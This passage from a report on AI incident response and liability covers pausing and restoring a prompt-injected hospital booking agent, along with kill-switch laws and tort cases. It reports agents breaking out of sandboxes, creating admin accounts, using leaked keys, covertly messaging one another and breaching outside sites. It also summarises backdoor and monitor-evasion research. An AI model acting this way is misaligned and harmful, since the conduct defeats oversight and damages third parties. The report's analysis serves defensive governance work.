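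The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones made a similar proposal in the House of Lords in September. The government rejected it, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model there wouldn't stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026). That is a strong argument against using a British shutdown to control what people do with a model abroad. It is much weaker when a compromised system in a British data centre is harming British patients, because turning off that copy would stop the harm. A minister would still need to shut down only that system, because shutting down the whole data centre might also cause the hospital to lose its patient records.

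In October the government proposed its own clause. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) objects to the broad discretion it would give ministers to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, and to the little time given to Parliament to examine it. Miller's *Cyber security* makes the opposite complaint, that the clause only lets the government gather information after an incident involving "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. MPs debated the bill in late November. In early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued that Britain could lose access to the best foreign models if it forced rules on AI firms, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*.

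Australia has gone further than any of these proposals. Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, as amended in 2021, the government can demand information about a serious cyber incident, direct a company to act or, as a last resort, intervene itself. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, can then access the company's computers, install programs, and change or delete data.

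Australia's home affairs minister can authorise intervention only if an incident affects critical infrastructure and seriously threatens the country's stability, defence or national security. Other regulatory systems must be unable to provide an effective response, and the company must be unwilling or unable to deal with the incident itself. The minister needs the agreement of the prime minister and the defence minister, and an authorisation lasts at most 20 days. Unlike H.R. 9917, the Australian law protects companies from claims for damages if they follow a direction in good faith.

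The Australian law covers computer programs in general, though it was not written for AI, and hospitals with intensive care units count as critical infrastructure. If a hijacked agent disrupted hospitals across the country, the directorate could probably remove it, but false texts from a single hospital would be too minor to justify intervention.

| Power | Who orders it | On what evidence | Who carries it out | What review follows |
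|---|---|---|---|---|
| US warrant under Rule 41 | A judge, at investigators' request | Probable cause, based on a crime | The FBI | Owners can go to court afterwards |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A finding that a covered incident has occurred | The company | Reconsideration by the Secretary; the D.C. Circuit |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | The developer | The judge decides before any suspension |
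| EU AI Act, Article 79 | A national authority | An evaluation that finds a risk and a breach of the Act | The provider or another responsible company | National courts; the Commission, if it or another country objects to a national ban |
| UK data-centre amendment (proposal) | A minister | Reasonable grounds to believe there is a catastrophic risk involving AI | The data centre, or officials if it breaks the rules | A report to Parliament; the High Court if officials act themselves |
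| Australian intervention | Home affairs minister, with two other ministers' agreement | A serious cyber incident that the company can't or won't handle | The Australian Signals Directorate | Courts can review whether the decision was lawful |

For an American hospital with one hijacked agent, the warrant is the most promising of these powers because it requires a crime but no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. The developer's best move may be to call the nearest FBI office as soon as it sees the false links, with its logs and a tested pause command ready, while it keeps trying to call the hospital.

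## Restoring the system and handing it back

Stopping the agent protects patients from more false texts, but it leaves the hospital with cancelled appointments, an attacker who may try again and no booking service. The hospital will want the agent back quickly, but rushing to restore it can be a mistake.

A few days before the Hugging Face break-in, agents in OpenAI's tests took over an internal server that supplied them with software, then overloaded it until it failed. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders took the server offline on 5 July 2026, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt server running the next day and resumed the tests on 7 July. Within about a day, agents had reached the internet again by a route the responders hadn't closed. Another team had noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and getting online,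 but the leaders handling the July incident didn't know how much that mattered.

A sounder recovery has seven steps:

1. Save copies of the weights, the logs and the agent's notes.
2. Find everything that the attacker or the agent changed.
3. Cancel and replace every credential the agent could have read.
4. Rebuild from a version that somebody has good reason to think is clean.
5. Test the rebuilt system, including against the original attack.
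6. Restart it one function at a time.
7. Return control to the operator, with a record of what changed.

### Saving evidence and finding the changes

Preserving evidence comes first because the later steps destroy it. Under the October 2026 practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA, organisations should keep the weights, the versions saved during training, the computing environment and the logs, as far as an investigation needs them. According to National Law Review, they should also keep a record of actions that the controls rejected. A record of a blocked attempt to open the prescriptions system, for example, would show the hospital what else the attacker wanted.

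The hospital can ask its cloud host for a snapshot of the running machine, since switching it off erases its working memory. It can't count on recreating the incident later. Participants in NIST's May workshop pointed out that an AI system may respond differently under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov.

Staff can find the changes by comparing the agent's notes, settings and permissions with a backup from before the hostile email. They shouldn't rely on the agent's account of what it did. The agencies advise having people verify the key facts and cross-checking them with models from a different family, presumably because a related model could share the fault. They also advise investigating similar agents. At OpenAI, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July staff had reported that everything using the affected family of models was shut down,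 but six days later they found another version still in use.

The hospital should replace the agent's logins to the calendar and texting systems, and any password that appeared in an email the agent read. An agent that has read other people's passwords could still use them after its own login is cancelled. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in storage anyone on the network could read, and used it to make themselves administrators.

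### Why a clean model is hard to get

If an intruder replaced the model file on the hospital's server, recovery is fairly simple. The replacement file doesn't match the hash the developer signed, and the hospital can reinstall the genuine file.

A backdoor that someone planted before the developer signed the model is much harder to deal with. It has no visible effect until its trigger appears, so the date of the first bad text is little help in dating the tampering, and earlier versions of the model may contain the same backdoor. The developer has to work out from its training records when the bad data or altered weights arrived, go back to a version from before then and repeat the later training. It also has to trace every model it built from the affected one. OpenAI stopped both training and use of such derivative models on 25 July.

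Retraining the faulty model is cheaper but less reliable. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. When they trained the models on prompts designed to provoke it, some got better at recognising the real trigger and behaved well otherwise.

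Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found a related problem in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). While training a model on coding tasks, they penalised it whenever a second model found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. When they applied too much of this penalty, the model still cheated often but hid its intentions. This suggests that a developer who trains a model until a monitor stops flagging it may have taught it to evade the monitor. Nobody had planted a backdoor in the model, so the result doesn't measure how well retraining removes one.

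Recovery should neither reinforce the behaviour behind the incident nor make future bad behaviour harder to detect, an approach the agencies call "training-safe recovery". If an agent got a high score by breaking into a server, for example, the developer should discard that score before training resumes.

Old notes in an agent's memory can reinfect a clean model. The safest course is to delete all the notes written since the hostile email and rebuild what the agent needs from the calendar and waiting list, which hold dates and names instead of free text. The hospital also has to remove the email from the inbox.

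OpenAI's July incidents show that cleaning only the model or only its surroundings can leave a problem in the other. The rebuild of 6 July wiped the agents' message board, but agents whose training had overlapped with the old board soon made a new one. On 19 July a different model was in use, but the storage still held the stolen key material.

### Testing before the restart

Before agents run again, the agencies want organisations to check that monitors, logs, network restrictions, permissions and the shutdown mechanism all work. They also suggest replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it.

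One clean replay is weak evidence of a fix, because the same model can react differently each time. Suppose the old agent obeyed the hidden line one time in five. Without any fix, a single replay would still look clean 80% of the time, but twenty in a row would all look clean only about 1% of the time (0.8 to the power of 20).

Replays also test only for known attacks. If another fault appears in one in a thousand ordinary requests, a test of 3,000 such requests still has about a 5% chance of missing it. A test like this is much more likely to miss a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase, since ordinary requests may never contain the phrase.

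OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a replay of this kind. The company had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after failures that its existing tests had missed. Before redeploying the model, OpenAI replayed a small set of those cases with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the rest to be of low severity. But in one missed case the model, without a good reason, logged in to its user's other machines and tried to get into colleagues' machines, which a hospital might not consider minor.

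The test should use the whole agent, with the instructions and controls it will have in service. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during a hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Testing the model alone might therefore greatly overstate the danger, while testing it with better controls than the hospital's would understate it.

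The hospital could then restart the agent in stages. For the first two days, the agent could only suggest bookings, which staff would enter. Next, it could write to the calendar at one clinic. It should resume sending texts last, with a ten-minute hold on each one. OpenAI is restarting its research in a similar way, approving each kind of work separately. In late August, its largest planned training run was still paused while staff tried smaller ones.

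### Who decides that it is safe

NIST, NSA and CISA advise working with independent outside auditors and restarting only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Whoever decides should write down the reasons and the remaining risk.

There is a good reason not to leave the decision to the people running the system. On 27 June, more than a week before OpenAI's server failed, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity and responders traced it to one of the tests. The on-call staff advised that the test need not be stopped. They may not have had all the facts, but people with an unfinished job at the weekend also tend to prefer to let it continue. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve a restart.

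Senior managers have reasons to hurry a restart, and few of them can judge a model's weights. A manager who simply approves whatever the engineers submit adds very little. Writing the conditions for a restart before any incident, when nobody is losing money, would help, as would having an outsider check whether the company has met them.

Restoring a customer-run system should require approval from both the developer and the customer. Usually only the developer can vouch for the model, while the hospital knows whether its logins, notes and staff are ready. The hospital should make the final decision to restart, because its patients bear the risk. The developer's assurance that it has fixed the model is only a first step, as the Mitiga co-founder argues in TechRadar. The customer still has to confirm that its own monitors would have caught the attack and review every permission before turning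 the agent back on.

### What the hospital should get back

Returning control means more than restarting the agent. The developer should give up any temporary access, and the hospital should delete the accounts it created for the rescue. The hospital should also receive a list of every change, with a way to undo each one where that is safe. For the booking agent, the list might look like this:

| Change | Who made it | How to reverse it |
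|---|---|---|
| Paused text messages | The developer's night engineer | Two named hospital employees end the pause |
| Replaced the agent's logins | Hospital IT staff | Issue new ones; the old ones stay cancelled |
| Deleted notes written since the attack | Hospital IT staff | Re-enter single notes from the sealed copy after checking them |
| Installed a clean model | The hospital, from the developer's signed file | Change to another tested version; the old one stays locked away for investigators |
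| Added a filter for links in texts | The developer | Switch it off in the agent's settings |

Lawyers may resist handing over such a record. National Law Review notes that the agencies' practices don't mention legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. It suggests having a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, to preserve that protection. This makes sense for a company expecting a lawsuit, but it could leave the hospital without the facts it needs to run its agent safely. The developer could give the hospital the list of changes and the technical cause, and keep its lawyers' analysis to itself.

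The hospital also needs a named person to complain to if the intervention broke something. That person should be outside the team that carried it out and should have a deadline for replying. Patients need a contact at the hospital, since some will turn up for appointments that the agent cancelled.

### How quickly outsiders heard in 2026

When an agent has damaged a stranger's system, the stranger can't start recovering until somebody notices the damage. In several of the 2026 incidents, that took months.

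The fullest timeline is for the Australian Medicare statistics portal. It comes from emails and texts released in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September.

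OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and then at least another 29 to report it. The amount of data makes the delay in finding it easier to excuse, but the delay in reporting it is hard to justify. OpenAI sets its own suppliers a 48-hour deadline, and a similar deadline would have eliminated nearly all of the reporting delay.

The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email was sent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why the government's systems hadn't detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records. The company told Information Age that the agent had read aggregate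 health statistics and internal file names (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

In the Philadelphia case, most of the delay came before detection. Anthropic's model sent the false tip on 18 July, but nobody detected it for 72 days, and Anthropic disclosed it publicly on 9 October. Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, according to TechRadar.

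Delays like these can destroy evidence, because many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. If Services Australia had done so, it would have started deleting its records of the breach on 17 September, two days after its staff confirmed the flaw.

OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). It was searching about 50 petabytes of data for more cases (Business Standard, *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity*, 2026). The company started with cases where its models may have got past security controls, disrupted a service or otherwise harmed a site. It usually withholds affected organisations' names, but they may identify themselves, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model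 Activity*.

The count doesn't show how long each organisation waited to be notified. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI is working backward month by month from the Hugging Face incident. The victims whose logs are closest to expiring may therefore be notified last.

Some outsiders learned of OpenAI's role from the press. OpenAI officials had known for weeks that agents had taken over a German wiki to use as a message board, according to LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*. But the company confirmed it only after Reuters published the story (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

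A developer could send the owner a short early warning that gives the suspected time of entry and asks the owner to keep the logs. The developer does need time to check its facts, and many false alarms would waste other people's effort, but if this suspicion turned out to be wrong, the owner would have lost only a little storage space.

### Cleaning up on someone else's site

Agents also leave things behind, such as the small test file on the Medicare server. OpenAI could presumably have deleted that file itself only by breaking in again, so it had to ask the server's owner to do it. The same applies to anything an agent posted through a stolen account, since using the stolen password to delete the post would be another unauthorised login.

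Public sites are less clear-cut, because anyone may edit a wiki. The Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) attributes a number of edits to OpenAI's agents, almost all of them tests in areas meant for practice. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, probably to misuse it for fetching data from other sites. An OpenAI employee could probably have reversed those by hand without breaking any law. But a clean-up bot would have needed approval, because Wikipedia requires bots to disclose themselves and get the community's approval. The agents had never sought it, and volunteers who had just seen one unexplained bot would have had good reason to block another.

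Deleting too early can also destroy evidence. During the Hugging Face incident, agents stored files in someone else's account on an outside service. OpenAI saved the files before having them removed, and its staff found Hugging Face credentials among them. OpenAI therefore contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies worked out that they were investigating the same attack.

A developer should therefore ask first unless the material is in its own account, and even then it should keep a copy and tell the site. If the material exposes someone's private data, the developer can ask the host to hide it immediately and decide about deletion later. OpenAI worked with the hosts when it found 53 cases in which agents had posted users' images to image-hosting sites at unlisted links. By 25 September the hosts had helped it remove most of them.

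Asking first can leave the clean-up to the victim. The German wiki's moderator spent tens of hours deleting pages one by one, according to Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki*. At one point the moderator was deleting about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400, and the clean-up continued for five weeks after the agents stopped. Engadget's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* quotes Wikimedia's technology chief, Selena Deckelmann, as arguing that companies profiting from agents must directly help repair the damage.

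Developers can do much of that work without changing the site themselves. OpenAI has its agents' logs, so it could send a moderator a list of every page the agents created and a script to delete those pages. The moderator could then check the script and run it. OpenAI could also offer staff to work under the moderator's direction.

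## Who pays when an intervention does harm, or never comes

Once the agent is running again, someone still has to bear the losses. Some patients have paid the scammer, others have missed appointments, and the hospital has paid staff to phone people all night. Suppose the agent also sent a nearby pharmacy's website so many false bookings that the site crashed. The pharmacy has no contract with the hospital or the developer. The attacker owes all of them money but has probably vanished, so the victims will look for someone else to pay.

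Whether the developer has to pay depends largely on whether it acted and how well. The table shows the main possibilities, mostly under US law.

| What the developer did | What the hospital could claim | What patients or the pharmacy could claim | The developer's main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted, and was right | Trespass, if it never agreed to the pause | Very little | Consent or necessity |
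| Acted carefully, but was wrong | Trespass, or breach of contract if the developer exceeded its permission | Negligence, which would probably fail | Reasonable grounds and careful checks |
| Acted carelessly | Breach of contract, gross negligence or trespass | Negligence, for injury or property damage | The contract's liability cap, against the hospital only |
| Did nothing | Breach of any promise to warn or act | Failure to warn, or product liability in the EU | No duty to act |

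### When the developer was right

Even a justified pause costs money, because staff have to make calls and some genuine reminders never go out. If the hospital signed the example clause and the developer kept to it, the hospital pays those costs, since it agreed to the pause.

If the hospital never agreed to the intervention, the developer may be liable even if it was right about the danger. The US statute that makes unauthorised access a crime also lets the computer's owner sue, usually only if the losses reach $5,000 within a year. But a hospital whose patients the developer saved from fraud would have little reason to sue, and would get little sympathy in court if it did.

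The developer could also plead necessity. In 1849 the chief magistrate of San Francisco had a house blown up to stop a fire from spreading. The owner sued for the goods he could have removed in time, and California's Supreme Court rejected his claim in *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), because the danger threatened the whole city. But someone who uses another person's property to save their own usually has to pay for the damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), a crew kept a steamship tied to a dock during a storm, and the waves drove it against the dock. Minnesota's Supreme Court accepted that the crew had acted sensibly but still made the shipowner pay $500.

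A developer that stops false texts to protect patients looks more like the San Francisco official, although a judge might not consider a few hundred stolen dollars a public disaster. If the developer stops a customer's agent mainly to protect its own network, it looks more like the shipowner and should expect to pay.

### When the developer was careful but wrong

Suppose the payment links were genuine. The hospital had started charging for missed appointments and forgotten to tell the developer, whose night engineer saw unfamiliar links and paused the texts. The example clause required the developer only to have reasonable grounds and record them, so the mistake isn't a breach of contract. A hospital that uses a hosted model may have even less protection, since Anthropic's standard terms exclude liability for suspensions.

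Without a contract, the developer is in a weaker legal position, because a reasonable mistake usually doesn't excuse a trespass. The developer still meant to interfere with the system, even though it misunderstood the facts.

Patients would normally have to sue for negligence, which means proving that the developer failed to take reasonable care. If the engineer compared the links with the hospital's list of approved sites and called the duty manager within 15 minutes, a patient who missed an appointment would probably lose the case.

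When a developer acts carefully but still makes a mistake, the hospital or its patients often bear the loss, though they did nothing wrong either. That seems unfair, but making the developer pay for every mistake could lead it to wait until it is certain before intervening, while real scams continue.

### When a rescue makes things worse

American and English law generally impose no duty to rescue a stranger, but someone who starts a rescue can become liable for doing it badly. Under section 323 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a person who undertakes to protect someone else must use reasonable care, and is liable for physical harm if carelessness increased the risk or if the other person relied on the help. Section 324A sometimes extends this liability to harm suffered by third parties, including when the rescuer has taken over a duty that someone else owed them.

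In *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955), a tug and its barge ran aground after the light went out in a lighthouse run by the US Coast Guard. The Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard didn't have to provide the light, but once sailors relied on it, the Coast Guard had to take care to keep it working or warn them that it was out.

A developer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it tells the hospital's duty manager at midnight that it has stopped the false texts, and she sends the staff home. But the hospital runs two copies of the agent, and the developer has paused only one. A patient who follows a false text to the wrong clinic and misses urgent treatment could argue that the developer's assurance left them worse off than if it had said nothing. The developer should therefore tell the hospital which copies it has paused and which it hasn't checked.

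English courts focus on whether the rescuer made matters worse. In *Capital & Counties v Hampshire County Council* (1997), a fire officer had ordered staff to turn off the sprinklers in a burning building, and the fire destroyed it. The Court of Appeal held the fire service liable. In related cases decided at the same time, it found that fire services weren't liable for merely failing to put out or prevent fires. By analogy, a developer that switched off the hospital's link filter while trying to stop the agent would be more likely to be held liable than one whose pause command didn't work.

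### Delta v. CrowdStrike

The most important pending case about a careless intervention involves CrowdStrike's Falcon, an ordinary security program that watches customers' computers for attacks. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one fault can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent customers a file that changed how Falcon recognised attacks. More than 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, and many crashed again whenever someone restarted them.

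According to Delta Air Lines' *Complaint* (2024), the part of Falcon that Microsoft had certified defined 20 data fields, and the update added a 21st. Falcon then tried to read memory it wasn't allowed to read, and Windows shut down. Delta says CrowdStrike would have found the fault by testing the file on one computer. CrowdStrike also sent the file to nearly everyone at once, when it could have started with 1% of machines, and it could not reverse the update remotely.

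Delta's staff therefore had to repair machines by hand. The airline cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, while United cancelled about 1,500, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025). Delta's chief executive said staff had to restart 40,000 servers and that Delta depended on CrowdStrike and Microsoft far more than its competitors did, which CrowdStrike disputes. Delta puts its direct losses at more than $500 million. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame the slow recovery on Delta's outdated systems and say the airline refused their offers of help.

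The dispute about consent is the most interesting part of the case for AI developers. Delta says it had left automatic updates off to control changes to its systems. Its contract also barred CrowdStrike from installing any unauthorised "back door" or "drop dead device". CrowdStrike argues in its defence that the contract authorised its access and updates, according to ch-aviation.

Each company may have had a different kind of update in mind. Falcon customers could hold back new versions of the program, but the files describing new attacks reached them anyway. CrowdStrike has since given customers control over those files too. Similarly, a hospital that has declined new AI models could assume it has also declined new filters. A good contract would list each kind of update separately.

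Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let the claims for gross negligence and computer trespass proceed. On trespass, she cited Delta's allegation that the update came "contrary to Delta's election not to receive automatic updates". On gross negligence, which is much more serious than ordinary carelessness, she noted that CrowdStrike's president had said the company did something "horribly wrong". She dismissed the fraud claim, at least for statements made before the June 2022 contract. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability and consumer protection claims.

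The judge was ruling on CrowdStrike's motion to dismiss, so she or he had to assume that Delta's factual claims were true and decide whether the law would then offer a remedy. Georgia judges dismiss a claim at this stage only if the plaintiff could prove no facts that would support it. The ruling shows that a supplier with a valid contract and no wish to do harm can still face a trespass claim over an update that the customer declined. The judge did not decide whether Delta's settings covered this file, whether CrowdStrike knew it lacked permission or whether the update caused the whole $500 million loss.

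Those questions remain open. CrowdStrike (2026) told investors in its report for the quarter to 30 April that discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, was continuing. No verdict or settlement seems to have followed.

Delta could also win and receive very little. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, says the contract limits any award to "single-digit-millions", which would be less than 2% of the claimed loss. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and security executive, told Security Management that such limits are normal in security contracts and often leave a winning customer with a nominal victory. Delta's best way around the cap is probably to prove gross negligence, because Georgia courts generally won't let a company use a contract to escape liability for that.

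A developer that installed a new model on the hospital's machines overnight, after the hospital had declined it and without testing it on even one copy, would be doing much what Delta alleges CrowdStrike did. It would be much safer from liability if it instead used the agreed channel to pause the texts for two hours, even if it chose the wrong night.

### What happened to the passengers

Airline passengers who missed flights also sued CrowdStrike, for negligence and public nuisance. A federal judge in Texas dismissed their case in June 2025 because the Airline Deregulation Act overrides such state-law claims (Bloomberg Tax, *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*, 2025). The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld the dismissal without giving reasons. In September a passenger asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the appeals courts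 disagree about how far the Act reaches (Curley, *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*, 2026).

Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* describes the passenger ruling as effectively protecting CrowdStrike from consumers' suits over its customers' disruptions. That protection comes from an airline statute, so it wouldn't apply if the hospital's patients sued the developer. But the patients would face another obstacle, because American negligence law mainly covers injury and property damage. A patient whose cancer grew while the booking system was down would have a much better claim than one who lost a day's pay.

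Many patients would find it easier to sue the hospital, which owes them care and chose to use the agent. Delta's passengers similarly brought a class action against the airline, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). The hospital could then try to recover the money from the developer, but the liability cap in their contract might limit the amount to a year's fees.

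### When the developer does nothing

Now suppose the developer sees the false links and does nothing. American product law may have required it at least to warn the hospital. Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), another influential summary by the American Law Institute, says that a reasonable seller would give a warning after the sale if four conditions hold:

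- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm to people or property.
- The seller can identify the people to warn and can assume they don't know about the risk.
- The warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The developer meets all four conditions if it has the hospital's telephone number and the agent is cancelling cancer appointments. Section 11, on recalls, is much more lenient towards sellers. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if it acted unreasonably and either a government order specifically required the recall or the seller had started one voluntarily. So in most cases, a developer that warns its customers but doesn't repair their copies has done enough under these rules.

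States don't all follow these sections, and AI models may not even count as products. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, found that courts had rarely considered whether software is a product. Most of those that had considered it said no, unless the software was part of a physical object. That may be changing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim over a Character.AI chatbot proceed, though that ruling too came on a motion to dismiss.

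Ordinary negligence law applies whether or not the model is a product. The developer might argue that the attacker caused the harm, but this defense works mainly when nobody could have foreseen the attack. Developers have publicly warned about prompt injection for years, so they would have trouble calling it unforeseeable. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that some courts have protected gun makers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, and states could split the same way over AI.

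The pharmacy might never learn that an AI system caused its crash, let alone which one. If it did, it could sue the hospital for running the agent carelessly, but a claim against the developer would be harder because the developer didn't run it. The developer's position is much worse when it runs the agent itself, as OpenAI did with the agents that broke into Hugging Face. It can't then claim to be a bystander, because a person whose conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm generally has to take reasonable care to prevent it, even if the conduct wasn't careless to begin with.

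### Does more control bring more duty?

Bryant Walker Smith, an American law professor, argued in *Proximity-Driven Liability* (2014) that as sellers gain more information about their products, and more access to and control over them, courts may expect more of them both before and after the sale. His main example was the connected car. A carmaker once lost track of a car after its first sale, but it can now learn how people drive the car, send them messages and change its software.

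A formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 shows how this could work. A person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, p, multiplied by the resulting loss, L:

B < pL

In the earlier example, where the hospital was fairly sure of an attack, p was 0.9 and L was 50,000 euros an hour, so pL was 45,000 euros an hour. If the developer can pause the texts with one command, B might be 2,000 euros in staff time, and doing nothing looks careless. If the developer has no channel, it might have to fly engineers to hundreds of customers, and B could be millions. Building the channel therefore raises the developer's legal risk, because it makes the precaution cheap.

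Smith was predicting how courts might reason, and section 11 still conflicts with that prediction on recalls. An objection in principle is that punishing companies for being able to help could lead them to build products they can't help with. If the hospital has refused any outside pause, a court could hardly require the developer to break the law by sending one. The developer would then have a duty to warn the hospital, perhaps repeatedly, and to ask the cloud host to act.

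### The new EU Product Liability Directive

European law goes further than American law in linking control to liability. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write the new rules into national law. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which didn't mention software.

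The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and caused their damage, but don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

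A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect was within its control and came from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Under the directive, being able to supply updates counts as control. So if a developer can fix the hospital's model and doesn't, it can't defend itself by showing that the model was safe when delivered.

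The directive doesn't itself require anyone to supply updates. Under its recitals, a manufacturer shouldn't be liable when the owner fails to install a safety update the manufacturer supplied. So a developer that can prove it offered the hospital a working fix has a good defence if the hospital ignores it. But the developer can't reduce what it owes a victim merely because an attacker exploited the defect.

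These rules are strict, but they cover only some victims and losses. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use professionally. A patient who became sicker after the agent cancelled a scan could have a claim under the directive, but one who paid through a false link couldn't, because the directive excludes purely financial losses. The hospital and the pharmacy would have to rely on contracts or national law.

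The hospital's model arrived before 9 December, so for now the old rules apply. But the new directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one. If the developer retrains the model to remove a backdoor and the hospital installs that version in January 2027, the new rules might apply to it. Adding a simple link filter probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification.

Britain didn't adopt the new directive. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as goods or electricity, which leaves it unclear whether software on its own counts.

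### Would giving up the power help the developer?

Given all this, a developer's lawyer might advise removing the intervention channel. Without one, the developer can't push out a faulty update, as CrowdStrike did, and a court is less likely to ask why it didn't act. The directive seems to encourage the same choice, because a manufacturer that can't supply updates may keep its defence against liability for faults that appear later.

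But the developer would still be liable for faults that were there from the start. A backdoor planted during training is already in the model at delivery, even if nobody notices for a year, and without a channel the developer can't limit the damage. Removing the channel could itself be negligent. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, courts treat a failure to follow the industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence. If most developers offered a remote pause, a developer that removed its own would have to justify that decision.

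For many products, companies won't realistically be able to give up the power to intervene. A developer that hosts its models can always stop them, and manufacturers covered by the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will have to keep a way to send updates.

For most developers, keeping a limited power to pause a deployed model and letting the customer install new models seems legally safer than keeping both powers or neither. The customer's approval gives the developer a good defense to a trespass claim, and much of the testing happens before a faulty update can damage every customer at once. But a developer that watches an attack and forgets to pause the model is still worse off than one that had no power to pause it.

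### Shields, compensation and insurance

Lawmakers could reduce that risk by protecting developers that intervene in good faith. Good Samaritan laws in American states protect people who give emergency first aid, usually unless they are grossly negligent. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act contains no such protection, even for companies that obey an order.

The main objection is that good faith is too low a standard for a company that can reach millions of machines. CrowdStrike presumably meant well when it released its faulty update in July 2024. A broad shield might have left Delta without compensation and given CrowdStrike less reason to test its next update. A narrower shield would be easier to defend if it covered only short pauses of named functions, required prompt notice to the owner, and excluded gross negligence and any change to the model.

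Even a narrow shield leaves the hospital paying for a mistaken pause, so it would be fairer to combine the shield with compensation. A company that asks an English court for an urgent injunction usually has to promise to pay the other side's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong, and American federal courts usually require a bond. A developer could similarly promise to pay the hospital's staff costs for any pause that proves unnecessary, without anyone having to prove carelessness.

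One objection to making developers pay for every mistaken shutdown is that they will shut down fewer systems, including some that should be stopped. A low fixed payment, such as 2,000 euros an hour, would reduce this problem and save the developer and owner from arguing about lost income. If a government ordered the mistaken shutdown, it should pay, but American owners often can't count on that. In *Lech v. Jackson* (2019), a federal appeals court refused compensation to a Colorado family whose house the police had wrecked while trying to catch an armed shoplifter.

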